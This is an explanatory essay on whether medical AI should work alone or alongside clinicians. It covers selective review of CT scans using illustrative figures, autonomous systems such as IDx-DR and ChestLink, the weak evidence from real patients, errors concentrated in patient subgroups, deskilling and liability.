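Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol have proposed giving AI and radiologists separate roles. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes three versions. The AI can prepare the case for the radiologist, the radiologist can go first and leave the report to the AI, or the department can assign each whole case to either the AI or a radiologist. For example, the AI might clear normal images by itself and pass abnormal ones to a radiologist. Rajpurkar does not think complete automation is the best approach on current evidence.

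This last arrangement is a form of selective review, in which people judge only some of the outputs. The system scores each case, and the hospital sets a cut-off that determines whether the system's answer takes effect or a person decides.

The sampling example from the section on periodic checks shows what this could mean for the CT tool. Of 10,000 scans, 500 show bleeding. The tool flags 1,400 scans and misses 50 bleeds. Another 1,000 scans score just below the flagging threshold and contain 30 of the 50 missed bleeds. Suppose radiologists read the flagged and near-threshold scans, and the tool clears the other 7,600.

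At two minutes a scan, selective review cuts reading time from 333 hours to 80. But no radiologist sees the 20 bleeds that the tool scored as normal with high confidence. If radiologists reading every scan would have caught 70% of these, selective review leaves 14 more patients undiagnosed. If they would have caught only 39%, the share of AI-missed cancers that breast-screening readers using AI found, it leaves about eight more undiagnosed.

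The hospital could use some of the 253 hours it saves to give radiologists more time on the scans they still read. Those 2,400 scans contain 480 bleeds. If hurried radiologists miss 5% of the bleeds, or 24, and more time would halve that number, they would catch 12 more. On these invented figures, selective review could be anywhere from slightly worse to slightly better than reading everything, and the hospital would have to measure both effects to find out which.

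Selective review also changes how the hospital learns about errors. A radiologist who reads every scan will sometimes find and report a bleed that the tool missed. Under selective review, nobody reports the 20 confident misses until a patient comes back sicker, so the hospital has to keep re-reading a large random sample of the cleared scans. It also has to check that the scores stay calibrated. If calibration slips, as it did in the systems that Kopanitsa followed, an unchanged cut-off could clear riskier scans than the hospital intended.

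A simpler problem with the CT tool is that it checks only for blood, while clearing a scan requires ruling out everything the radiologist would have looked for.

The best evidence from real patients comes from a study by Zeltzer of 461 visits, which Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler cite in a reply that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. The AI, which declines some cases, questioned the patients in an online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patients and had access to those recommendations, but their decisions were rated worse than the AI's recommendations.

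Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that such a system gave no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. The cases were virtual urgent care visits for simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, and the physicians who judged the treatments were not blinded. The treating physicians had access to the recommendations but may not have read them. The result supports letting AI handle clear, simple cases and leaving the rest to people, but it gives much less support to letting AI handle everything.

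### Systems that already act without review

A few medical systems are allowed to work alone, all on narrow tasks. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the images. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and the others are due for another test in a year. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report chest X-rays on its own when it finds nothing abnormal, while radiologists read the rest.

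Utah began a pilot in January 2026 in which software from the company Doctronic renews some repeat prescriptions. Under the plan, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software continues without them.

In retinal screening and chest X-rays, a person still sees the patients the system flags as ill, so the main danger is a false normal result. In a prescription renewal, a clinician has already chosen the medicine, and the software mainly has to detect when something has changed. Retinal screening software may also test people with diabetes who skip their eye examinations and would otherwise have no test at all, a benefit that accuracy figures don't measure.

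Adjusting a dose may suit AI as well, because it is soon clear whether the last change worked. Medical Economics describes a 2023 randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while patients whose clinicians adjusted it needed more than 56.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act would not forbid such systems, but Article 22 of the GDPR could be an obstacle if a false normal result counts as a decision that significantly affects the patient.

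### From written cases to patients

Most of the evidence for AI working alone comes from written or simulated cases, in which somebody has already collected the important facts. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine. Only 1,048 used real patient data, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. Bentegeac and colleagues, citing the same review, report that models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those models are now obsolete, and current ones would probably win more often, but written cases would still differ from real patients.

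Some comparisons also put physicians at a disadvantage. In one that Emanuel and his co-authors cite, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

Robert Wachter, a physician who writes about AI, accepts that AI will often beat doctors when it has a curated set of facts. He cited an Oxford study as evidence against using AI alone. In the study, lay people described cases to AI, which then diagnosed them much less accurately than it did from the written cases. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that those people were describing somebody else's symptoms. One participant described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache", which a real patient would be unlikely to do. This criticism is fair, but frightened or confused patients can also leave things out. Wachter now expects AI to learn to handle messy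 cases, and bases more of his argument on what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments.

**A tool that makes fewer errors overall can still make more errors for some patients.** Suppose a tool makes 50 errors on 1,000 scans and radiologists make 100. Fifty of the scans come from patients with recent brain surgery, and on those the tool makes 15 errors and the radiologists 6. A hospital that switched entirely to the tool would halve its total errors but more than double those for the surgical patients. If it sent the surgical patients' scans to radiologists and the rest to the tool, the total would fall to 41, fewer than either would make alone. But the hospital would know to do this only if it had measured errors for the surgical patients separately.

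*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) gives real examples of such groups. Software trained on patients of mixed ages can fail badly on children's wrist X-rays, because growing bones look different. The paper also describes a test of five general-purpose models on a head CT scan, in which one mistook a stroke caused by a blocked artery for a bleed and put it on the wrong side of the brain. Newer models have since replaced all five, and one case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows how serious a single error can be, because drugs that dissolve clots can make a bleed much worse.

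They also object to selective review. If AI takes the routine cases, clinicians are left with the hardest ones and may lose the skills to handle them. In the CT example, the share of scans with bleeding in the radiologists' pile would rise from 5% to 20%. Radiologists would see many more bleeds per hour but far fewer scans without bleeding, and trainees learn to recognise a bleed partly by seeing scans without one. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need doctors who can manage without AI during a power cut or cyberattack, so somebody will have to pay for them to practise working without it.

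**Responsibility for harm is a separate question from accuracy.** Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Both worked on the trial by Goh and colleagues, so they know the evidence that AI can do better alone. They think AI cannot take over weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk or taking responsibility for the outcome.

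Emanuel agrees that liability is unresolved, and expects the public to be less forgiving of a death caused by a machine than of one caused by a doctor. US regulation and liability rules still assume a supervising clinician, according to epocrates, and payment systems have no category for care without one. If a patient dies from one of the 20 bleeds the AI confidently missed, no radiologist will have signed the scan. The family would have to claim against the provider that built the tool, or the hospital that chose the cut-off knowing that some bleeds would fall below it.
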